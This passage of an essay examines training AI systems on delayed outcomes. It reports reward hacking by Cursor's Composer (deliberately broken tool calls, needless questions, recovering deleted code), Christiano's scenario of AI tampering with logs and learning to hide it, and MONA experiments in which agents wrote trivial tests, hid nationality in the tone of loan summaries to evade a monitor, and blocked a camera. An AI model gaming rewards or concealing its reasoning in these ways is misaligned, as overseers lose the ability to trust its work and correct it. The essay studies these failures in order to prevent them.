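Some shortcuts would also get past every later check. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained its model Composer 2.5 partly by deleting features from working programs and having the model rebuild them, with tests to check the result. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model once used a leftover cache file to work out what a deleted function had looked like. Another time, it decompiled old files to reconstruct the code it needed. Users would have kept that code, and it might have lasted for years, because it was probably correct. But the reward was meant to teach the model to write features,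 and the model had recovered them instead. Cursor discovered this by monitoring what the model did, and waiting for later results would not have revealed it.

### What maintainers reject

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers from three open-source projects to find out whether maintainers would accept code that passes tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports their verdicts on 296 AI-written changes for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in open-source software. The maintainers weren't told which changes came from AI.

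The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so METR treated 68% as full marks. A model would score 50% if maintainers would merge 34% of its changes. Even with this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower than on the automated tests, and maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of these had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the problem.

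The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer can respond to a reviewer's comments. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so today's gap is probably different. But newer models still fall short when people judge their finished work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

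The 68% figure suggests that merges are a noisy reward for training. Reviewers would still reject about a third of the changes from an agent whose code was as good as the accepted human code. Training can average out this noise over many changes, but not a reviewer's consistent preference for code that looks tidy.

A merge also doesn't always mean that a person approved the code. Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, which tracks agents' activity on the software-hosting site GitHub, looked at 230 merged agent changes in established projects in May and June 2026. No human other than the author had reviewed 44% of them. In a sample of 268 from July and August, Amplifying put the share at 54.5%, and the median time to merge for Claude Code's changes was 20 minutes. A merge this fast, with no reviewer, is hardly a late signal. If the shop rewarded its agent for merges and let it approve its own changes,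 the agent could earn the reward every time.

This may partly explain why merge rates in ordinary use can be much higher than METR's. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) cites a study by Watanabe and colleagues in which maintainers merged 83.8% of 567 changes that Claude Code wrote. Selection probably matters too, since developers can discard an agent's bad attempts before a maintainer sees them.

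### Code that lasts

Cursor measures lasting quality with its Keep Rate, which Heule and Katz define in *Continually improving our agent harness* as the share of an agent's code that is still in the user's program after a fixed time. Cursor uses it to compare versions of the software around its models. That time could in principle be an hour or a year, so the Keep Rate is easy to adapt to longer waits.

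There is less evidence on how agents' code fares after months than on whether it passes tests and gets merged. Daniel Vaughan's *Agent-Generated Code Churns Faster* (2026) summarises an analysis of 110,000 proposed changes, in which developers rewrote or removed agents' code sooner than other code. It also cites industry surveys in which teams using AI to generate code had 41% more of this churn. These teams may differ from others in other ways, and developers also rewrite good code when plans change, so I would not treat 41% as the effect of AI.

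One of the suggested causes, though, is a fault that appears late. Agents tend to write a near-copy of an existing function when they could reuse the original. The copy passes its tests, and a reviewer may not notice the duplication. Months later, when the shop changes its discount rules, a developer has to find and correct every copy.

Survival is still only a proxy for the quality of code. Code that nothing uses will survive indefinitely, and code that suppresses error messages may survive because nobody can trace the fault to it. The shop could also remove a discount box that works well because the shop no longer offers discounts. If it merges 30 changes a day, a fault that appears after six months has about 5,400 possible causes. Developers can rule out most of them, but doing so for every fault would take a lot of time.

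### Training Composer on real users

Cursor has gone furthest in public with training on what users do about an hour later. It started with a faster signal, for a feature called Tab that suggests a developer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if Tab suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

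0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so Tab should stay silent when p is below 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted 28% more of those it made. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and had to look at far fewer bad ones.

In March 2026, Cursor described a similar system for Composer, an agent that can read files, run commands and edit many parts of a program. The main part of Composer's training takes place in simulated programming environments, but Cursor also trains it on interactions with real users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, and that training with real users avoids the errors introduced by simulating them.

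Each cycle begins with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version of Composer. Cursor converts the users' responses into rewards and updates the model's weights. It then runs the new version through its own tests, including the CursorBench benchmark, to check that nothing has become much worse. If the results are good, it releases the version to users and starts again. The cycle takes about five hours.

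The speed keeps nearly all the data fresh. Jackson and colleagues say stale data would raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even with fresh data, the signal is so noisy that they need large batches to make progress.

In a live comparison, this training improved Composer 1.5 on three measures. The rate at which its edits stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%.

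A hypothetical example shows why the batches must be large. If users had kept 80% of edits before, a 2.28% relative increase would raise that to about 81.8%. By Chou's sample-size formula, a test would need about 5,900 edits in each group to detect the difference. If the gain had built up evenly over 20 versions, detecting one version's contribution would take 400 times as many edits, or about 2.4 million per group. A company with fewer users would have to update less often or accept more updates in the wrong direction.

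The gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. Persistence and dissatisfaction are also close to what the training rewards, so they would probably improve even if part of the gain came from gaming. Composer learned to game the reward in at least two ways.

### Broken commands and needless questions

Composer works by issuing *tool calls*, which are commands to do things like read a file or run a program. Cursor originally left examples with invalid calls out of the training data. Composer learned to deliberately issue an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, so that it would never receive the negative reward.

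This could happen even though the broken calls received no reward. When Composer made a real attempt at a hard task and failed, training made that kind of attempt less likely. Broken calls were discarded rather than penalized, so their share grew. If a success is worth +1 and a failure −1, a real attempt with a 20% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.6, which is worse than the 0 from a discarded example. Cursor fixed this by counting broken tool calls as negative examples.

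The other case was harder to spot because asking the user a clarifying question is often good behaviour, and Cursor wants Composer to do it when a request is unclear. But part of the reward came from Composer's edits, so Composer could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a question instead. The reward function never discouraged asking, however many questions Composer asked, and the share of responses with edits began to drop sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate of editing, but it doesn't describe the change.

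Waiting longer, even a year, would not have helped here, because Keep Rate leaves out edits that Composer never makes. Suppose users keep 90% of routine edits and 40% of risky ones, and Composer makes equal numbers of each. Its Keep Rate is 65%. If it replaces all the risky edits with questions, the rate rises to 90%, but Composer makes half as many edits. To detect this, the company would need to count the tasks Composer was asked to do as well as the edits it made.

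Jackson and colleagues think that training on real users makes gaming a bigger risk but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and will complain if it isn't, so each attempt at gaming works as a bug report. I find this only partly convincing because the argument assumes that the reward captures what users want, and in both cases it didn't. They also credit monitoring, not complaints, with catching the needless questions.

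### Longer tasks and "crisper" feedback

Most of Composer's tasks are still short, so it gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks in the background and return to the user only every few hours or less often. The feedback will then be "less frequent but also crisper", because the user will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. A developer who looks at one edit to the checkout page has to guess whether the discount box will work, but can test it with a code once the page is finished. This shifts the feedback from foresight towards hindsight.

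Longer tasks also produce much less data. A user who responds every ten minutes gives 48 verdicts in an eight-hour day, while one who responds every four hours gives two. If each verdict were equally noisy, Cursor would need 24 times as many users to learn as much. Any task that ran for more than five hours would also finish after Cursor had replaced the model version that started it.

METR's latest results suggest that this problem is coming quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures an agent's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025 this was about an hour. By November 2026 it was up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and it was doubling about every 3.6 months. Another year at that rate would bring it to about 270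 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Agents usually work faster than people, so users might not wait that long, but they would still give a single verdict on weeks' worth of work.

The trend in METR's time horizons is better established than the exact horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while systematic errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Horizons in everyday work may also be much shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at an 80% success rate, estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

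One likely reason for the difference is that many real tasks can't be checked quickly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where computers can check solutions, but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Agents may therefore be improving fastest on the tasks that depend least on delayed feedback.

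Feedback on a complete result gives a clearer measure of whether the work is good, but makes it harder to tell which step was responsible. Composer 2.5 already works through attempts of hundreds of thousands of tokens, in which one bad tool call among hundreds barely changes the final reward. To help assign credit to individual steps, Cursor inserts a written hint at the step that went wrong and trains the model to act as it would have with the hint.

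### Events that have already happened

Some late outcomes are available immediately because they happened in the past. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, used this to train a forecasting model. They collected 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. For each question they picked a random date while betting was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model then gave a probability p that the event would happen. Since the researchers already knew the answer y, which was 1 for yes and 0 for no, they could calculate the reward at once:

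R = −(p − y)².

The square (p − y)² is called the *Brier score*, and lower is better. It rewards honest probabilities. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for a forecast of 100%.

GRPO, a standard training method, nearly undid this. It divides each attempt's advantage by the spread of rewards for the same question, which hides how large an error was. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and one attempt forecasts 90% while another forecasts 100%. The 100% forecast scores 0.01 better if the event happens and 0.19 worse if it doesn't, so it is worse on average. But after GRPO's division the two differences count equally, and the 100% forecast gets the higher reward nine times out of ten. The model trained this way put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division,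 the figure was 7.9%, though the model sometimes produced gibberish until the researchers added penalties for it.

The best version also trained on 100,000 automatically generated questions. Turtel and colleagues tested it on 1,265 later questions, combining seven forecasts for each:

| Forecaster | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 0.250 |
| Model before training | 0.215 |
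| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 |
| Model after training | 0.190 |
| Polymarket's prices | 0.151 |

Training closed about 39% of the gap between the original model and the market. The model had 14 billion parameters, probably far fewer than o1, one of the leading models of its time. In a simulation that placed one small bet on every question, the trained model made $52 and o1 made $39.

The main danger is that a question gives away its own answer. A misdated news article can reveal it, so Turtel and colleagues had another model flag suspicious headlines and removed those questions from the test. Choosing only resolved questions can also give away the answer. A question such as "Will the minister resign before July?" closes in March if the minister resigns in March, but otherwise stays open until July. A set of resolved questions collected in April would therefore include only those where the minister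 resigned. To avoid this, the researchers tested only on questions that were due to close before they collected the data. They also showed the model each training question once, in date order, because a model that sees questions again learns their answers instead of how to forecast.

Leaks are harder to prevent when an agent can search the web, since a search today may return the result of last year's election. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids this by training agents on a continuing stream of live questions, whose answers don't exist yet, and rewarding them based on the real outcomes. However, the rewards are delayed until those outcomes are known. The paper also describes work by Jeen and colleagues, who instead used about 10,000 already resolved questions to train a model with 120 billion parameters. The training improved the model's results on a forecasting benchmark.

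Training on past events has the stricter requirement that the model's action must not have affected the outcome. An election has the same winner whatever the model forecasts, so one recorded result can score every possible forecast, and the model can't earn reward by changing the result. By contrast, the television shop's records show that a customer returned the $1,010 television, but not whether the same customer would have kept the $1,438 one. The shop can't use that record to score an assistant that gives different advice.

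Most of a coding agent's work has the same problem, because nobody knows how long new code would have survived in last year's program. The shop could still use old changes to train a model that predicts which changes developers will later undo, since its predictions can't affect what has already happened. But if the shop used those predictions to reward a coding agent, they would become a surrogate for the real outcome, and the agent might learn to write code that the model wrongly predicts will last.

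### Simulating the rest of the conversation

When the action does affect the outcome, designers can simulate what follows. RLHS simulates a customer's purchase after the conversation ends. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) simulates the rest of the conversation, in order to train an assistant that asks useful questions early. Rewarding only the next reply tends to discourage such questions.

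Their reward for a reply m is

MR(m) = E[R*(conversation so far, m, simulated future)],

where R* scores the whole conversation and the expectation is an average over several simulated continuations. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user and knows what the user is trying to achieve. To save time, the simulation usually runs for only a few turns. R* adds up a score for completing the task, a penalty of up to 1 for the amount of text, and a mark from another language model for qualities such as interactivity.

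In one example, the user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. An ordinary assistant wrote the code at once but also converted the text to lower case and removed common words, which the user didn't want. CollabLLM first asked about the user's preferences. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the ordinary reply because it looked more complete. Both replies scored zero for code correctness, since one was wrong and the other contained no solution. The benefit of asking, which was working code, appeared only when the rest of the conversation was simulated.

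Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in this way and compared it with the same model instructed to ask questions. Task performance rose by a relative 18.5% on average. The absolute gains were smaller, with correct solutions to mathematics problems rising from 12.5% to 16.5% and working code from 11% to 13%. Interactivity rose by 46.3%, but this is less impressive because the reward included a score for it.

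The improvement carried over to people. In a study with 201 participants who wrote documents with an AI assistant, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%. These users rated the finished document, so their judgments had some of the clarity that Cursor hopes for, but the study did not measure what readers thought of the documents.

The assistant also learned to ask too many clarifying questions. Wu and colleagues tested it on a separate set of clear and ambiguous questions. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16.3% for the original model. But it answered only 72.3% of the clear questions directly, compared with 90.4% before. These figures imply that the original model would choose correctly between asking and answering more often whenever fewer than about a third of the questions were ambiguous. Some participants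 complained that the assistant asked them to repeat things they had already said.

Composer asked needless questions because it couldn't be penalised for code it didn't write. CollabLLM may have asked them because a simulated user is easy to question. The simulated user has a clear goal and keeps replying, and each exchange adds only a little text, whereas a real person may lose patience and leave. An assistant trained for longer could learn to rely more heavily on the simulated user's replies.

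Simulating the conversation also removes a protection that RLHS had, because its simulator never saw the assistant's sales talk. A simulated user has to read every message to reply, and the judge of interactivity reads them too. The task score is safer from this influence because Wu and colleagues compare the final work with a known solution, which the messages can't change. But advice on careers or relationships has no known solution to compare against, so the assistant's reward would depend on how a simulated person responds to being persuaded.

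## When a longer wait gives more room for gaming

Suppose the shop trains its assistant on whether customers return their televisions within thirty days. Customers who believed a false claim about 8K resolution find out at home, and most send the television back. But if the assistant also tells them that a new screen takes six weeks to reach its full resolution, they will still be waiting for the picture to improve when the thirty days end. If the assistant also answers complaints, it has a month to talk people out of returns, and if it keeps the returns log, it can record returns as exchanges.

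All of this is tampering, and the system would have had no time for most of it if the signal had been a star rating at the end of the chat. Late signals are harder to game when the consequences of bad work become visible during the delay, but a system that can act during the delay may be able to hide them.

### Training on what turns up later

In 2022, Barak and Edelman suggested in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that people working with short-term AI systems might match ones that make long-term plans. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that companies could accidentally create AI systems with long-term goals while trying to stop short-term cheating.

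His example is an AI that writes software for a business. The company can read the code and the AI's explanation of it, or it can run the code, measure the computing resources it uses and see what users say in the first hour. Running the code is usually more informative, especially if the AI programs better than its reviewers. The argument then has four steps:

1. Rewarding the first hour's results favours good software, but it also favours software that hides trouble, for example by altering logs or deleting users' complaints.
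2. The company discovers some of this tampering much later. It might talk to users directly, notice that they aren't coming back, or find that the resource measurements were fake.
3. The company labels these cases as bad and trains on them.
4. Training removes the kind of tampering that the company found. The new policy may have stopped tampering, or it may tamper only in ways that the company won't have caught by then.

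If the model still tampers, it now has to account for what people will discover weeks later, even though its task takes an hour. Carlsmith's distinction applies here, because the episode is as short as before but training has extended the period over which consequences matter. The company can do this without slowing training down, by rewarding each task at once with its best guess and revising the reward as more information arrives. If the company keeps training away every problem it can find, the remaining failures will be those it can't find or can't correct.

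Christiano compares this to *overfitting*, in which a model learns the quirks of its training examples and then does badly on new ones. The company wants an AI that does nothing bad, but it trains on whether anyone eventually noticed something bad. An AI can fit that data perfectly and still behave badly where nobody looks.

This can happen even if the company never trains on the bad cases and only discards the systems responsible. Christiano imagines that 95% of AI systems have short-term goals and 5% have long-term ones. The short-term systems tamper whenever doing so benefits them immediately, so later checks tend to catch them. Suppose each round removes 90% of the short-term systems and none of the long-term ones. The share with long-term goals then rises from 5% to about 34% after one round and 84% after two. Honest systems would also survive the checks, so the result depends heavily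 on how many there were at the start, which the checks can't show.

Ben Edelman, posting as benedelman, objected that companies would have to ignore the problem Christiano describes. Hiding tampering almost perfectly sounds very difficult to him, even for a superhuman AI, and he expects some of the damage to show. Competition might push companies to reward outcomes despite the danger, but the tampering would still have to be hidden well enough for managers to expect no losses from it. Edelman thinks the disagreement may depend on who is harmed. A company's carbon emissions harm almost entirely other people, whereas a badly behaved AI is more like a bad employee or shoddy accounting, which put the employer at risk and which companies already take costly precautions against.

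Christiano agreed that dangerous tampering would almost certainly hurt profits to some extent, and that AI systems wouldn't be very good at tampering until training made them so. But if a problem is common enough to hurt profits, a company can often remove it quickly by training on the cases it has found, and this training may teach the AI to hide better. He expects companies to adopt a real solution if there is an easy one. Otherwise he expects strong pressure to take the quick fix, partly because each company will think a competitor will take it anyway.

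The objection works well for televisions, because the customer can see the fault and the shop loses the sale. It is weaker when the people harmed don't realise it, like the chatbot users who went on believing the conspiracies an assistant had encouraged. Losses also give a company a reason to act, but not a reason to prefer a real solution if a quick fix stops every loss it can see. For the first step, Christiano offered what he called a wild guess of a 40% chance that tampering with measurements becomes a significant problem if developers keep using roughly the same techniques. He also thought experiments could most likely show whether a trained system refrains from tampering or has overfitted to the checks.

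Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, sees a broader danger in outcome-based training on long tasks that involve influencing the world. In a presentation in early 2024, he put the chance of catastrophe from such training at 20–25%. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, his late 2025 essay, repeats this figure without updating it, although it lowers his estimate for a different danger from 5–10% to 1–5%. Hubinger argues that a task such as running a business for years rewards an agent for gathering resources and influence. Enough such training may produce an agent that consistently pursues its own long-term goals. That agent would have a reason to behave well during training, to keep training from changing those goals.

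Hubinger wrote that developers had not yet really encountered this problem because they did little training on long-term goals in the real world. This is one researcher's judgment, and it concerns long tasks more than long delays in feedback. But rewarding an assistant for keeping customers for a year, when it talks to them every month, would involve both a long task and a long delay.

### Removing the reward for preparation

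Some gaming needs preparation. An assistant that gains control of the returns log in its first chat gets no reward for it until later, when bad sales stop appearing in the log. Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking, meaning that at least two of the steps are necessary, so none is enough alone. Their method, MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), removes the reward for the preparatory step.

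Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the action at step i to raise the expected value of

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …, up to the end of the episode,

while MONA adjusts it to raise only

rᵢ + approvalᵢ.

The overseer bases the approval on a prediction of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans, but each step has to look worthwhile to the overseer.

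Suppose that taking over the returns log earns the assistant nothing immediately and 0.3 points in later chats, and the overseer scores the step −0.1 because the request seems odd. Ordinary training with the same step scores and no discounting uses the total of 0.2, so it reinforces the takeover. MONA uses only the −0.1, so it discourages the takeover.

The overseer doesn't have to recognise the request as tampering. In the interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), Lindner, one of the method's lead developers, expects the first steps of a tampering plan to look strange for the task. Scoring those steps slightly below a normal action is enough to keep training from favouring them.

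Farquhar and colleagues also prove a theorem about *control incentives*. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if it could earn more by controlling that quantity directly. When an ordinary agent chooses an action, it has a control incentive over the current and all later states and rewards. A MONA agent has one only over the current state, reward and approval. The proof uses a diagram of which quantities affect which others. In MONA's diagram, no later reward feeds into the total that training maximises for the current action.

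A MONA agent therefore still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about what it is doing now. The theorem is also about what training rewards, so it doesn't establish how a model will behave. A model that already tended to prepare for gaming, for example because of its earlier training, might continue to do so.

### Easy tests, coded loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same step-by-step rewards. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, on two-step tasks.

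In the first setting, the agent wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to solve it. A language model scored the tests for correctness, and the code's score depended on the share of those tests it passed. The setting represents work that people can check only with the agent's help. Ordinary training taught the agent to write tests that were correct but trivial. For a function that counts items in a list, it might test only an empty list and then write code that always returns 0. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on thorough tests kept out of training. The agent trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

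Filan asked why MONA's agent didn't write trivial tests as well, since a trivial test can be correct. Lindner thinks the language model that scored the tests also gave higher scores to thorough ones, although its instructions were to check correctness. The team didn't try a scorer that ignored thoroughness. Ordinary training used the same scorer and still led to trivial tests, so the shorter horizon made a difference. But it probably worked only because the scorer rated good tests at least slightly higher.

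In the second setting, the agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

The agent from ordinary training scored higher than is possible without using nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing. The agent had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, it described a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it warned of an "extremely low margin". The agent trained with MONA scored about as high as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality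 didn't affect its performance.

About three months after publishing the paper, the team reported that it had accidentally reversed the monitor's score in one loan experiment, so the agent earned a reward for mentioning nationality. The results were almost the same. The team suspects that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to bring up nationality in a loan decision, so hinting at it was easier to learn than stating it. If so, an agent can learn to conceal its reasoning even when training doesn't punish it for being open.

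The third setting is a small grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A step that puts a box in the hole earns 1 point, and any other step loses 0.01. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can push one box in front of the camera and then get both boxes into the hole. An exact planning method let the researchers vary the optimization horizon. With a one-step horizon and accurate approval, the agent delivered one box as intended. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. But even with large errors, it did well without gaming at some horizon.

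The team later began training from a policy that already blocked the camera, and MONA removed the behavior. This shows that MONA can correct the trick after an agent has learned it, as well as keep an agent from discovering it.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the team's released data for a neural-network version of this setting. With ordinary training, the agent gamed the task in 91.5% of cases and did it properly in 7.7%. With MONA, it gamed the task in 0% of cases and did it properly in 99.9%. Heath didn't repeat the full neural-network training, so this check confirms what the original data contain but isn't an independent replication.

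The approval in those runs came from the known value of the intended behaviour, which designers of a real system wouldn't have. Heath therefore also tried approval from two simple models trained on examples, one to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and the other to predict whether it would lead to gaming. In the best run the agent never gamed, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath tried most versions only once. An agent that fails this often has little opportunity to game, so we don't yet know whether learned approval is safe.

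### When the approval already contains the outcome

Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval in the loan task on evidence of what an action leads to. After the agent wrote a summary, a second model that stayed fixed during training read it and made the loan decision. The score for that decision became the approval for the summary.

The gaming came back. The agent learned to make its summaries more positive or negative depending on nationality, and the second model's decisions followed the tone. The optimization horizon was still one step, but the reward for that step now included the result of the next one. The agent could therefore increase its reward by influencing the second model's decisions, even though it no longer gained from coordinating with its own later ones.

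Approval can depend on outcomes to different degrees. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce it, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| Source of the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer imagines finishing the task personally | Plans that the overseer couldn't carry out earn nothing |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Good plans that the overseer doesn't understand earn little |
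| A prediction market or research team makes the prediction | It may foresee a high reward without reporting that gaming causes it |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulation | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing the gaming |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulation | Gaming that works in the simulation earns approval |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | The incentives are those of ordinary reinforcement learning |

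They expect the second method to be the right one in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments. People can often judge a plan that they couldn't have thought of, so the second method leaves the agent more room than the first.

Better forecasts, such as those from a prediction market, can make approval less safe. Filan points out that an overseer who doesn't foresee the benefit of a tampering plan won't reward it, and one who understands the whole plan will reject it. But an overseer who foresees a good-looking result without seeing how the plan produces it might reward the tampering. Lindner thinks this is unlikely when a person just imagines what will happen next, though he agrees that a prediction market could fail this way. Filan adds the case of an AI that hands part of its work to a company or another program. The overseer may correctly expect the work to meet its specification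 without knowing what the contractor will do to meet it.

A surrogate index is in the same position if a company uses its predictions as approval. The index may accurately predict that an action will raise the late outcome, but it does not evaluate how the action does so.

### What MONA gives up

MONA doesn't stop gaming that fits into a single step. In the programming setting, an agent could write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, without any earlier preparation. The researchers added a penalty for long programs to discourage this. Flattery also usually takes a single step. Ordinary chatbot training resembles MONA in optimising one rated reply at a time, and it still produced the flattering version of GPT-4o.

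Designers also have to decide how much work counts as a step. A company could judge an agent's approach after an hour of work instead of judging the result after a day. Lindner would choose the longest step within which the model can't do catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. A longer step gives the agent more room to find good strategies but makes gaming within the step harder to spot. Shorter steps need more judgments, and Lindner expects collecting them to cost more than the simpler training saves.

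MONA also gives up good strategies that overseers can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought the move was a mistake, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who scored moves in advance would probably have marked it down.

Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks the example overstates the loss. Lee took the move seriously as soon as he saw it, and commentators found it unusual but understandable. Some opening moves by AlphaGo's successors would be harder to approve, because people see their point only after looking about ten moves ahead. Filan suggested training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval and measuring how far it surpasses the amateur. That would give a better estimate of how much performance is lost than arguing about one move.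 Lindner expects such systems to do considerably better than their overseers, because he often recognises a good research proposal that he wouldn't have thought of himself.

In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time. They advised more monitoring first, because developers could still detect most gaming and correct it before it did serious harm. They made an exception for cases where a monitor might miss some disguised failures and even a low rate of them would be unacceptable. AI systems have become much more capable since then, which weakens the case for relying on detection, but the evidence for MONA hasn't grown to match. In June 2025, Lindner said the project had most lacked realistic tests, and Heath worked only with the grid.

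### Whether the system can act during the lag

RLHS's hindsight feedback seems to conflict with MONA, which keeps results away from the evaluator. Farquhar and colleagues discuss this conflict and think foresight feedback will be safer for superhuman systems, with other methods to deal with single-step gaming.

Hindsight feedback removes the reward for misleading a rater about one action, for example by falsely claiming that a television has 8K, while MONA removes the reward for taking steps to influence a later evaluation, such as taking control of the returns log. A shop that uses only hindsight feedback may therefore still reward taking control of the log, and one that uses only MONA may still reward the false claim if the overseer believes it.

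Which danger is greater depends largely on whether the system can affect the measurement during the lag. Suppose, as before, that customers keep the right television 90% of the time and the wrong one 10% of the time. If another department handles returns and the assistant can't contact customers after the sale, recommending the right television raises the chance of a reward by 80 percentage points.

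Now suppose unhappy customers have to go through the assistant to return their television. Each week it talks half of the remaining unhappy customers into keeping theirs and puts the others off until the next week. Anyone still unhappy when the return period ends sends the television back.

| Return period | Right television kept | Wrong television kept | Reward for the right advice |
|---|---|---|---|
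| Assistant can't intervene | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| One week | 95% | 55% | 40 points |
| Four weeks | 99% | 94% | 5 points |

With a four-week period, good persuasion after a bad sale adds 84 points and good advice before the sale adds 5, so training would mostly teach the assistant to handle complaints. In the break-even model for deciding when to wait, this effect would appear as a bias in the late signal that grows with the lag.

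The example assumes that customers notice the fault immediately. If they need three weeks to notice it, a one-week period is useless. A longer period lets more customers find the fault but also allows more persuasion, and the shop has to weigh one against the other. It could avoid this choice by having returns handled by people or software that the assistant can't influence. Similarly, forecasters trained on past events can't influence the outcomes.

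Access may also explain why simulated results reduced gaming in RLHS but restored it in the loan experiment. The RLHS simulator was never given the assistant's sales talk, whereas the model that decided the loans was given the agent's summary.

Separating an agent from the measurement is harder when it does long tasks. A coding agent may write the tests, logs and error messages that people later use to judge its code. Each extra week before the judgment gives it more chances to change them, and a more capable agent can use more of those chances. For this kind of work, having an overseer approve each step has a clearer advantage over rewarding the final result. Cutting off access also doesn't stop an assistant from using its first message to influence the later measurement, as with the claim that a screen needs six weeks. An overseer who reads that message and knows about televisions can give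 it a low score immediately.

### Keeping a late outcome in reserve

A company can also leave the late outcome out of training and use it only to decide whether to accept a finished system. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025) uses an invented example to show why this can work better than training on the outcome. Suppose developers have many training methods, but only 10% produce an aligned AI, meaning one that pursues what its developers want. They have a test that 90% of aligned systems and 10% of misaligned ones pass, but a small change is enough to make a misaligned system pass.

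If the developers save the test for the end and discard every system that fails, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned systems out of 100 pass, so a system that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developers penalise failure during training instead, the misaligned systems will probably change just enough to pass, and the chance will stay near 10%. Unlike the 50%, which follows from the assumptions, the 10% is a judgment about how training is likely to behave.

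The benefit depends on how good the test and the methods are. A second independent test of the same quality would raise the chance of alignment from 50% to 90%. But if only 1% of the methods work and aligned systems are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a system that passes the test has a 2% chance of being aligned.

Some selection remains even when the test stays out of training. Half of the systems that pass in the main example are misaligned ones that the test missed, which is a milder form of Christiano's concern. Developers who use the results to decide what to try next add more selection, though much less than training does. Developers also have to discard a lot of work, because with 18 systems in 100 passing, they would need between five and six attempts on average to get one that passes. If each test took a year and they tried one system at a time, they would wait more than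 five years on average.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* replies that training on the test can still be the better choice. For a system that passes,

odds of alignment = P(pass if aligned)/P(pass if misaligned) × odds before the test.

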